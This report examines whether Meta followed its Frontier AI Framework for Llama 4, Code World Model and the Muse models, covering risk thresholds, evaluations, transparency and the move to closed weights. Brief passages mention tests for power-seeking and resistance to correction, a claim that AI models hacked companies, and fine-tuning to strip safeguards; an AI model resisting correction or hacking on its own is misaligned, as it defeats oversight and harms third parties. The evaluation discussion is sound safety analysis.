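# Has Meta kept to its Frontier AI Framework since Llama 4?

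## What did Meta promise in its Frontier AI Framework?

The Frontier AI Framework is a policy on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. Meta, the US company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published it on 3 February 2025. The framework describes how Meta will test its most advanced AI models, who will approve their release, and when Meta will hold a model back or stop building it.

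At the time, Meta's main AI models were the Llama family of large language models, which produce text and computer code in reply to a prompt. Meta released them with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the parameters the models acquired in training, run the models on their own machines and alter them. In a closed release, people can use a model only through the developer's products or servers. Fortune (2024), covering a Llama launch that April, called Meta a longtime champion of open-source research and described AI as the company's top priority, ahead of the metaverse.

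A company that runs a closed model can patch it, block a user or switch it off, but nobody can recall an open release. Meta can take down a download page, but existing copies will keep working, and anyone who has one can fine-tune it (train it further) to remove safeguards or add skills. Most of the protection therefore has to come before release, from testing and from the decision whether to release the model.

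### The commitments Meta signed in Seoul

Meta wrote the Framework to keep a promise it made in May 2024, when it and fifteen other organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline, but some other signatories missed it. In the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twenty signatories and only twelve published policies.

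Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, check whether a model has crossed them, and state in advance what they will do if it has. In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy the model. According to a closing note on definitions, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the note does not specify who should be able to do so.

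Two of the eight numbered paragraphs cover publishing and reporting. The seventh commits companies to telling the public how they are carrying out the rest, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they cannot publish with trusted actors, such as their home government. The eighth commits them to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and whether they are following it. Companies also agreed to publish any change to their approach, with their reasons. Meta's own policy, nine months later, promised less reporting than this.

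### From first plan to release decision

Meta (2025) divided the work on each model into three stages: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, decide.

In the first stage, staff set out their plans for the model, including its expected abilities, intended uses and computing power. They choose a "reference class" of comparable models, from Meta and elsewhere, and track the new model against it during development. If they expect the model to go well beyond the current frontier, they first run a threat modelling exercise, a structured search for ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Meta also promised to hold such exercises periodically, with expert workshops, but did not say how often.

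Testing begins on a first checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through development. Evaluators look for "enabling capabilities", the skills without which a given attack could not work. If these are missing or weak, training continues and staff keep monitoring the model. Otherwise, evaluators run harder tests of whether the model would actually let someone carry out the attack. These can include red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful help out of the model, and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with a control group that has only existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and older AI models. Meta promised to test a model with the tools an attacker might add to it, and with the planned type of release in mind, but it did not commit to a fixed set of tests.

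Meta's examples of mitigations are fine-tuning, misuse filtering, sanctions screening, geographic blocking and staged release. Some of these are much less effective once someone outside Meta has the model's weights, since they can undo the fine-tuning and leave out the filter.

In the last stage, the research or product team and other reviewers consider the risk that remains after mitigation. A leadership team then approves the release or asks for more testing or more safeguards.

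### Threat scenarios and thresholds

The Framework covers cybersecurity risks and risks from chemical and biological weapons. In each of these two domains, Meta listed three catastrophic outcomes, with one or more threat scenarios for how someone could use a model to cause each outcome. In one of the cyber scenarios, an AI system breaks into a well-defended corporate network and carries out the whole attack by itself, ending in ransom or the theft of trade secrets, either quickly or for far less than criminals would charge. Meta's example of a capability that would enable this is professional-level skill at complex hacking challenges.

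The framework lists only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, unachievable with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta withheld the detailed steps of each scenario and the full list of capabilities each would need, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency and security.

Everything then turns on which of three risk thresholds Meta assigns.

| Threshold | Meta's definition | What Meta will do | Who has access |
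|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release | Depends on the release strategy |
| High | Significant uplift, but the model does not enable any threat scenario | Do not release; mitigate until the risk is moderate | A core research team |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development | A small number of experts |

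Both of the stricter rules in the table have exceptions. Meta can release a high-risk model once safeguards reduce its risk to moderate. If a model seems critical, Meta first pauses development, looks for mitigations, and checks whether some other obstacle would still prevent the catastrophe. If there is one, Meta can add new threat scenarios to the Framework, repeat the assessment, and reclassify the model as high-risk. Development stays stopped only if Meta finds no such obstacle and the mitigations are inadequate.

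Still, these are real commitments. Meta's policy was one of eight, out of the twelve that METR compared, that contained conditions for halting development. Meta's glossary also counts use inside its own products as a kind of release, so outsiders can infer from the table that whenever Meta offers the public a frontier model, open or closed, it should already have judged the remaining risk to be moderate, whether or not it publishes that judgement.

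### Why "uniquely enable" is a demanding test

Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as an "essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Even if the model can do everything the scenario requires, evaluators must also conclude that the attacker could not have succeeded with another company's model, a hired specialist or ordinary software.

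One argument for outcome-based thresholds is that the same coding skill can be used to repair software or attack it, so a threshold based on skill alone would catch many harmless models. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, describes outcome-based thresholds as an attempt to account for this dual use. Meta likewise wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" merely because a model had a capability.

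Meta did not address how to classify a model when a rival has already released one with similar capabilities. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, objected that it was unclear how to interpret "uniquely". Suppose a rival's released model can carry out the corporate break-in, and Meta then builds one that can do the same. Meta's model would not be critical, because it would not uniquely enable the break-in. It would not fit the definition of high either, because a high-risk model does not enable any scenario. Uplift studies compare a model with existing AI models, so the measured uplift might be small, which would point towards rating the model moderate and releasing it.

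Meta's reasoning about barriers has the same weakness. Meta argued that each threat scenario is an essential part of the route to catastrophe, so if its model does not uniquely enable the scenario, that part of the route stays blocked. This is true if the model fails at the task, but not if both it and others succeed, because then that part of the route is already open.

### What the text leaves open

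The Framework contains no numerical thresholds. Meta explained in a footnote that evaluation science was not yet robust enough to provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", which may well have been a fair account of the science in early 2025. Instead, experts deliberate and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment. Two careful people could therefore look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model can be released, and an outsider would have no figure to check either judgment against.

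Meta also said it would weigh potential benefits along with risks when deciding how to develop and release any model below the critical threshold. That includes models at the high threshold, which seems to conflict with the table's flat "do not release" for those models. Meta did not explain how much a large expected benefit could affect the rating.

The framework also does not require any outside check. External experts may join the workshops, the risk assessment and the red teaming "where relevant" or "where appropriate", so Meta decides when to involve them. The framework does not provide for an auditor to confirm that staff followed the process.

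Meta wrote that it planned "to continue sharing relevant information" about development and evaluation through model cards, research papers and guides for companies that use its models. A model card is a short document describing a model's training, uses, test results and limits. Meta did not promise to publish catastrophic-risk results for each model, or the threshold it had assigned. It also said it intended to keep releasing models openly, in line with the Framework's processes, but did not commit to doing so.

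It is also unclear which models the policy covers. The opening section applies it to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, the same wording as in the Seoul commitments, but the glossary defines frontier AI as only models that exceed them. In April 2026 Meta rewrote the policy and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and the new version's change log uses the narrower wording to describe the old definition. Under the narrower definition, the first version does not cover a model that only matches the most advanced ones, and Meta would not have to do any of the testing described above on it. This matters for Llama 4, which Meta released two months after publishing the policy.

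### How the first version scored against other companies' policies

Researchers graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in a study first released in December 2025 and later revised. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers read only the frameworks, and marked down loose wording such as "may consider".

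Meta scored 21%, fourth of the twelve. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers set an aspirational standard that no AI company had been trying to meet.

Meta's best score was 27% for analysis and evaluation, one point behind OpenAI. The researchers rated its threat modelling the strongest of the twelve and praised Meta for clearly committing to halt development and laying out a process for doing so. Its worst score was 15% for governance, against a median of 20%. They found no internal audit, no board committee overseeing AI risk and no set frequency for evaluations. Meta got 25% for sharing results because its wording, "plan to continue", is weaker than a commitment. The researchers also found no procedure for withdrawing a model after release, which they attributed to Meta's habit of releasing models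 openly.

These scores don't measure conduct, so a company can score well for a rule it ignores. The researchers acknowledged that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that has good practices but documents them poorly from one that documents good practices but doesn't follow them. They reported that another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, had given Meta 5%. They attributed such differences between scorecards to other raters also counting things like safety research and model cards.

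### Three tests of compliance

Judging Meta's conduct means asking three things about each release.

One question is whether Meta ran the process, which means choosing a reference class, testing for the cyber and the chemical and biological scenarios, and reviewing the residual risk before approving the release.

A model's release implies that Meta rated its risk as moderate, but the release alone is poor evidence that Meta assigned a rating and acted on it.

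The first version of the Framework required less public transparency than the Seoul commitments Meta had agreed to in May 2024. Meta could release a model with a model card too thin for others to check its compliance and still follow that version, but it would fall short of the Seoul commitments.

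## Did Meta follow the Framework when it released Llama 4 and Code World Model?

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights on 5 April 2025. On the same day, it built Llama 4 into its Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Both models take in text and images and produce text and code. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion.

Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters whose outputs Meta had used to train Maverick in part. In August 2026 Meta's *Llama 4* page still offered only Scout and Maverick for download. The only reason Meta gave at launch for not yet releasing Behemoth was that its training was unfinished, so Behemoth is not an example of Meta withholding a model under the Framework.

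### What the model card contains

Meta's main safety document for Llama 4 was the model card. The copy on chipmaker NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page has a short section on three "critical risk areas": chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and cyberattacks. Child safety is outside the Framework, but the other two areas cover both of its domains.

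Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors" planning or carrying out a chemical or biological attack. For cyberattacks, it said it had used threat modelling exercises to work out which skills an attacker would need from a model, then built challenges requiring those skills and ran them on Llama 4 and "peer models".

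These steps resemble the early ones in the Framework, so the card is some evidence that Meta ran at least part of the process. The evidence is weak because Meta did not name the tests or the peer models, and did not mention a review of residual risk or a leadership decision.

The card gives no scores or conclusion for chemical and biological weapons. Researchers at Stanford quoted a version in which Meta concluded that Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes", but that sentence is missing from NVIDIA's copy. Neither version gives figures on cyberattack risk, mentions the Framework, or assigns a risk threshold.

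Meta did publish numbers on other subjects in the same card, including Maverick's score on a set of graduate-level science questions (69.8%) and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training (1,999 tons).

A technical report could have filled the gap. In the Framework, Meta referred readers to its Llama research papers for details of the safeguards on earlier models. Meta published no such paper for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, also found no preprint. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) comes closest, but outsiders compiled it from public material, and it carries a notice that it is not an official Meta publication.

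Meta did not clearly break the Framework, but it fell short of the Seoul commitments. Those allow exceptions where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but it is hard to see how publishing the word "moderate" would have done either.

### Stanford's transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 items worth one point each. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities published this third edition of the index in December 2025, with Llama 4 as Meta's entry. Meta scored 31, against an average of about 40. It had scored 60 in the 2024 edition.

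The drop probably overstates how much Meta changed, because the researchers left only nine items unchanged and made some of the others stricter. Still, other companies were scored on the same items, and Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Only Mistral, which lost 37, fell further than Meta. Meta also can't blame the researchers for overlooking something, because it was one of seven companies that submitted their own answers.

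The individual items are more relevant to the Framework than the total score. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* includes twelve consecutive items on risks, safeguards and release decisions, and Meta earned points on two of them. It earned one for naming the risks it had considered and the other for disclosing risk thresholds, which it did by linking to the Framework. It earned none for risk results, for evidence that its safeguards worked, or for naming outside testers. Meta could have earned a point on outside testing by stating that nobody independent had tested the model before release, but it made no such statement.

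Stanford CRFM asked whether Meta had evaluated Llama 4's risks before release and published the findings. Meta replied with a passage from the Framework about how it reviews residual risk and how a leadership team approves a release. Stanford CRFM gave Meta no point because it had described a procedure without disclosing any results.

### Did the Framework cover Llama 4 at all?

Meta could argue that Llama 4 was not advanced enough to fall under the Framework, at least under the narrower of the Framework's two definitions, which excludes models that only match the frontier.

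This defence has some force for Scout and Maverick. At launch, Meta compared Scout with small models such as Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. It said that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and that it roughly equalled DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.0 Flash was its developer's strongest model by then. In the post, "most advanced" means the most advanced Llama models.

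That argument is weaker for Behemoth. Meta said Behemoth outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, though it claimed the lead only among "non-reasoning models", which excludes models that work through a problem at length before answering. By Meta's own account, then, Behemoth at least came close to the frontier. If that is right, Meta should have run the Framework's early tests on it, because the Framework applies during development as well as at release. Meta published nothing about any such tests.

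Two of Meta's own actions, taken together, also make it difficult to argue that Llama 4 was outside the Framework's scope. When Stanford's researchers asked about risk evaluation for Llama 4, Meta quoted the Framework, which would be an odd answer if the policy did not apply. Five months after the launch, Meta used the Framework to assess a much smaller model. Neither action proves that Meta had assigned Llama 4 a threshold.

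### The leaderboard score

The public argument over Llama 4 was mostly about a different kind of test, LMArena. Visitors to this website compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating for each model. At launch, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second on the site. Meta said an "experimental chat version" had achieved this rating, but that was not the version people could download.

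Within days, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was a custom version tuned to appeal to human voters. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who then led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of standard benchmarks. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Testing many variants and publishing only the best result raises the expected score, even if all the variants are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.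 LeCun had fallen out with Meta's new AI leadership, but this was still an admission from someone who was senior at the company when Llama 4 was released.

The Framework has no rules about advertising or about scores for general ability, so this did not breach it. It does affect how far readers can rely on Meta's unsupported statements. Meta had published a score for one version of a model while releasing another, and outsiders found out because they could test the released version themselves. They had no score for catastrophic risk to compare, and Meta did not state in the card which version of Llama 4 its experts tested.

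### The Code World Model report

Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Maverick's total, and is built to write and reason about computer code. Meta released its weights in September 2025 together with a preparedness report. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model posed no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem", and Meta gave that as its reason for releasing the weights. The full text, in a copy dated 11 May 2026 (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026), places the model within the Framework's moderate threshold.

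The team ran the same tests on Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, three open models that anyone could already download. The argument is that if Code World Model did no better than these, releasing it would give an attacker little new.

For cyber risk, the main public test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, limited to 15 minutes each, and passed if any attempt succeeded. The team also had the models try to break into ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box and attack programs in twelve private Meta challenges. For biological risk, several tests covered practical problems in laboratory work.

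| Test | Code World Model | Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (challenges passed, of 40) | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 | – |
| Hack The Box (machines compromised, of 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Meta's private challenges (passed, of 12) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% | 33.0% |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% | 31.0% |
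| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% | 22.0% |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (BioLP-Bench) | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% | – |

On a separate test of hazardous knowledge, Code World Model scored lowest of the four models in biology (78.1%) and chemistry (64.6%). It also scored lowest on the questions Meta had commissioned about laboratory work with stand-ins for dangerous agents.

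Meta slightly overstated the results when it wrote that Code World Model "consistently performs at or below the level" of the other models on chemical and biological tests, since it beat Qwen3-Coder on BioLP-Bench by more than the margin of error. But gpt-oss-120b scored higher still on that test, and on every test in the table at least one other model matched or beat Code World Model. As far as these tests go, the comparison therefore supports Meta's conclusion that the release added little.

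It also fits the Framework, since Meta measures uplift against what is already available. But a model can add little and still be harmful, and the report does not establish that this one is harmless.

The team tested for only two of the three catastrophic outcomes that the Framework lists in each domain. It did not test for large-scale automated fraud in the cyber domain or the development of novel biological weapons in the other, but Meta still gave the model a moderate rating for both domains as a whole.

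The other gap is that the report describes no harder follow-up to the biological tests. The Framework lists PhD-level proficiency in the relevant specialty as an example of an enabling capability for a biological attack, and a model strong enough in such capabilities should go on to harder tests. Code World Model roughly matched human experts on three laboratory tests, but the report mentions no further step such as an uplift study with human participants. Meta could reasonably answer that a score on written questions falls well short of showing a PhD scientist's proficiency. The Framework leaves that judgment to its experts, but the report does not show that they made it.

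The team was fairly open about other limits. It gave the models only two basic tools in the hacking tests and ran none of those tests in a realistic corporate network, so real attackers might get more out of the model. It also went beyond the Framework by testing honesty, where Code World Model did much worse than gpt-oss-120b. It tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction but withheld the results, saying that research in this area was too immature to interpret them.

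### What Maverick's scores imply about Llama 4

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also contains catastrophic-risk results for Llama 4 Maverick, which was one of the comparison models. The report came out five months after Llama 4 became available to download.

In the cyber tests, Maverick passed 7 of the 40 Cybench challenges, the fewest of the four models, and compromised none of the practice machines, even though the team had told it which types of vulnerability were present. This was far below the professional standard in the Framework's cyber example, so Meta could easily have defended a moderate cyber rating in April.

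The biological results are harder to interpret. Maverick scored above the human experts on all three laboratory tests, although only the molecular biology result was outside the margin of error. The scores suggest that in April Meta had a model with enough biological knowledge to warrant a closer look, though they don't show that it could help someone make a weapon. Biology is also the area where the model card gives no conclusion.

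The reasoning behind the later release also doesn't apply to Llama 4's release in April. Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b came out in the summer of 2025, so Meta could not have used them as a baseline for Llama 4. It would have needed other comparison models, and it has never said which ones it used. The September scores also don't show what Meta's staff saw before the launch, or whether they ran the same tests. The scores make it more likely that releasing Maverick was consistent with the Framework, at least on cyber risk, but they are little evidence of whether Meta followed the Framework's process.

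### Testing for malicious fine-tuning

The most questionable decision in the Code World Model assessment was to leave out malicious fine-tuning. The team did so because it assumed that a malicious user "is not an expert in large language model development". It called fine-tuning a valuable direction, citing OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, and said it intended to try it in future evaluations.

The assumption doesn't suit an open release, because an attacker doesn't need to be an expert if one expert fine-tunes the model and posts the result for others to download. The assumption also fits poorly with the Framework, in which Meta said it had considered state actors as well as small groups. Meta also promised in the Framework to assess how a model's capabilities "might be enhanced", and fine-tuning is one of the most obvious ways to enhance the capabilities of a model with open weights.

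Meta could read the Framework more narrowly. The passage on how staff will prepare a model for testing mentions the tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act in steps) that an attacker might add, but not fine-tuning by attackers. It also lets Meta take costs and access to computing power into account.

The omission may also have made little difference to the result. One purpose of malicious fine-tuning is to stop a model refusing, and refusals were rare in the biological tests. Attackers could also fine-tune the three comparison models, so Code World Model might still have been judged no more dangerous than the others. But that assumes fine-tuning would make all four more dangerous by about the same amount, which the team did not check. Code World Model is much smaller than any of the others, and a small model that already codes well could be cheaper to turn into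 a hacking tool.

On balance, leaving out fine-tuning went against the plain meaning of Meta's promise, though the wording is vague enough for Meta to deny a breach. Outsiders can debate this only because the team published its methods, which Meta had not done for Llama 4.

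## Why did Meta become more cautious about open weights?

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, an argument for open models. He wrote that open models would be safer, because governments and other institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check as long as everyone had models of a similar generation. He also wrote that Meta would lose little by giving a model away, since competing models would be close behind anyway and Meta did not depend on selling access to its own.

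He did leave an exception. Dataconomy quoted him as saying on a podcast that year that if there were a qualitative change in what a model could do, and Meta felt it was "not responsible to open source it", the company wouldn't.

### How Meta Superintelligence Labs began

In June 2025, two months after the poor reception of Llama 4, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. It also hired Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its first Chief AI Officer. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, Kahn (2026) attributes a sweeping reorganisation to the failure of Llama 4.

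Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). It absorbed the Llama teams, the AI product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research lab. It also added a new group to build the next generation of models. Meta hired researchers from rival labs, reportedly offering some of them hundreds of millions of dollars.

The first sign of a change in release policy came in mid-July 2025. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Wang and other senior members of the lab had discussed dropping Behemoth, the unfinished Llama 4 model, and building a closed model instead. Meta announced no such decision.

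### The memo of 30 July 2025

Two weeks later Zuckerberg published a short Meta memo, *Personal Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses human intelligence in every area. Most of the memo is about giving everyone a personal AI system, and only one paragraph deals with openness.

Zuckerberg began that paragraph by saying that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible. He then said it would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". But he added that a free society requires Meta to "aim to empower people as much as possible".

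Many readers saw the middle of the paragraph as the newsworthy part. In *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*, Bellan (2025) called it a signal that Meta was changing its plans for releasing models. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, Nolan (2025) thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

That was a fair guess about where Meta was heading, but the memo committed Meta to very little. Zuckerberg's warning was about superintelligence, which Meta did not have, and he named no model, specific danger or test for deciding what to keep closed. He also did not mention the Frontier AI Framework, which Meta had published six months earlier for this kind of decision.

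On that day's earnings call, someone asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking had changed. He said it had not changed much. Meta had always released some models openly and kept others back, he said, and would continue to do both. He raised two practical concerns before safety. Some models were becoming so big that few outsiders could use them, and he wondered whether sharing those was "primarily helping competitors". He then said that approaching "real superintelligence" raised "a whole different set of safety concerns". Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his answer at length.

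The claim of continuity is only partly convincing. Meta had never promised to open everything, but Zuckerberg was now raising a concern about helping competitors that he had dismissed a year earlier.

Nor did Meta stop releasing weights straight away. It released Code World Model openly that September.

### The closed launch of Muse Spark

In December 2025 Bloomberg, also citing unnamed people, reported that MSL was working on a model code-named Avocado, which Meta might launch as a closed product the following spring. Meta itself confirmed on 8 April 2026 that its next main model would be closed, when it launched Muse Spark, the first model from MSL.

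People could use Muse Spark on the meta.ai website and in the Meta AI app, and Meta offered selected partners a private preview to build on. Kahn pointed out that this made the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because outside developers could buy access to those.

Meta said it hoped to open later versions. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg also wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models. Neither statement included a date. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's technical launch post, gives no reason for withholding the weights.

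### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which mainly argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent hacking system, he argued, nobody's computers would be safe, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to find and fix weaknesses. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that he was more worried about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

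He wrote that, from this point of view, the most dangerous scenario would involve leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves", even if they justified it as responsible. This makes it awkward for Meta to cite safety when it withholds weights, although a closed release doesn't literally fit his description, because people can still use the model.

On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg wrote that labs should keep reducing the risks in their models, but that there was little history to show how likely such attacks were. He added that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Waiting for harmful examples suits closed models better than open ones, because Meta cannot recall open weights after the first one appears. It is also in tension with the Framework, in which Meta promised to look for these dangers before release.

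The essay also announced that Meta's independent directors would have to approve the safety standards for releasing a model, and would check each release against them. Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". The word "resume" is an admission that there had been a pause, which Zuckerberg had not been willing to say in July 2025.

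Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, did not accept the argument. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked what made Meta think anyone could control something exponentially more capable.

### Which Muse models are open

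On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model only five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*).

The open version took another nine weeks. Meta called it Muse Spark Open, which slightly obscured which version it was based on. Because Muse Spark 1.3 was already out, some observers suspected that the open model was a newer one that safety training had damaged. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought it much more likely to be version 1.2 with extra safety training. The title of *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) supports this. It was announced by PyTorch, the software project whose tools developers use to fine-tune the model.

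This was the position of Meta's main Muse language models by early December 2026:

| Model | Launched in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Closed at first; open since 15 October as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed; Meta had not decided at launch whether to open it |
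| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |

In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the Wonder models as the company's most capable. Meta offered them through its API, which lets developers connect their own software to a model on Meta's servers. Three days later, it released the weights of a model that was two steps behind. Meta has therefore gone back to open releases, but whereas it opened the finished Llama 4 models at launch, it no longer does so with its best model.

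### Safety, money and Llama 4

Llama 4's reception explains the reorganisation, and probably much of the gap in open releases. Meta spent about nine months rebuilding how it trained models, so it had no new flagship to release openly during that time. Zuckerberg's remark about MSL being "up and running" supports this. But the rebuilding can't explain why Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights after finishing the model.

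Revenue explains more of Meta's caution. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's income, because Meta wasn't selling access to it. That argument weakened in July 2026, when Meta launched its developer API alongside Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg's August essay also includes a plan to charge people who want more computing power. Meta has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres and other AI infrastructure, which gives it a reason to seek a return.

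The licence for Muse Spark Open also suggests that Meta had commercial motives. Lambert explains that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model, and that products built on it must display "Built with Muse". These terms limit how much a large competitor can profit from Meta's work, but they don't reduce catastrophic risk, because someone planning an attack would ignore them. Meta released the far smaller Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions.

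Zuckerberg's point about size has held up less well. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 4 Maverick, and Meta promoted it as a model people could run at home on two high-end Apple desktops.

Commercial motives can also favour openness. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Zuckerberg presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones, and asked the US government to remove restrictions on training data that he said held American developers back.

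The remaining explanation is safety, which was a consideration at least for Muse Spark Open. Meta gave this model extra safety training because it would run without the filters and monitoring that Meta uses on its own servers. This shows that Meta saw open weights as riskier than closed ones.

Business reasons seem to explain the pattern better than safety does. Either would lead Meta to hold back its strongest models, but only business reasons explain the licence, and Zuckerberg put the point about competitors ahead of safety. This is an inference from what Meta did, and the people who made the decisions may have weighed these reasons differently.

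### Did Meta ever withhold weights because of a risk threshold?

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the first Muse Spark as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and as moderate or lower afterwards. Some of those safeguards, such as detecting persistent misuse and monitoring suspicious users over time, work only while people use the model through Meta. If Meta had released the weights, it would have lost these safeguards, and the rating might have stayed high.

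That would have been a good reason under the Framework to withhold the weights, but Meta did not cite it. In the summary of its findings, Meta used the lower rating to justify releasing the model inside Meta AI, and did not say whether it had considered an open release. If Bloomberg's account was right, Meta was already leaning towards a closed model four months before it published the rating.

The later models make the link between risk ratings and openness less clear. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says that staff could not rule out high risk before safeguards in the chemical and biological domain or in cybersecurity. Three months later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a more advanced model. The extra training may have reduced the risk enough. If so, a high rating before safeguards does not by itself keep a Muse model closed.

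Meta cited its framework's thresholds when it opened the weights of Muse Spark Open, writing in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". In the July 2025 memo, the August 2026 essay and the Muse Spark launch post, Meta did not cite a threshold as a reason for keeping a model closed. According to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Meta had not decided whether to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it launched the model.

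### Why a closed release is weak evidence either way

Closing a model did not break the Framework, because in the first version Meta stated only an intention to keep releasing models openly.

A closed release does not by itself show that Meta applied the Framework, because the rule for high-risk models covers closed releases too. Keeping the weights can help Meta bring the risk down to moderate, but Meta must still assess the model. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the first version, described a less strict rule. It took Meta to be saying mostly that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, though it might still offer the model through an API.

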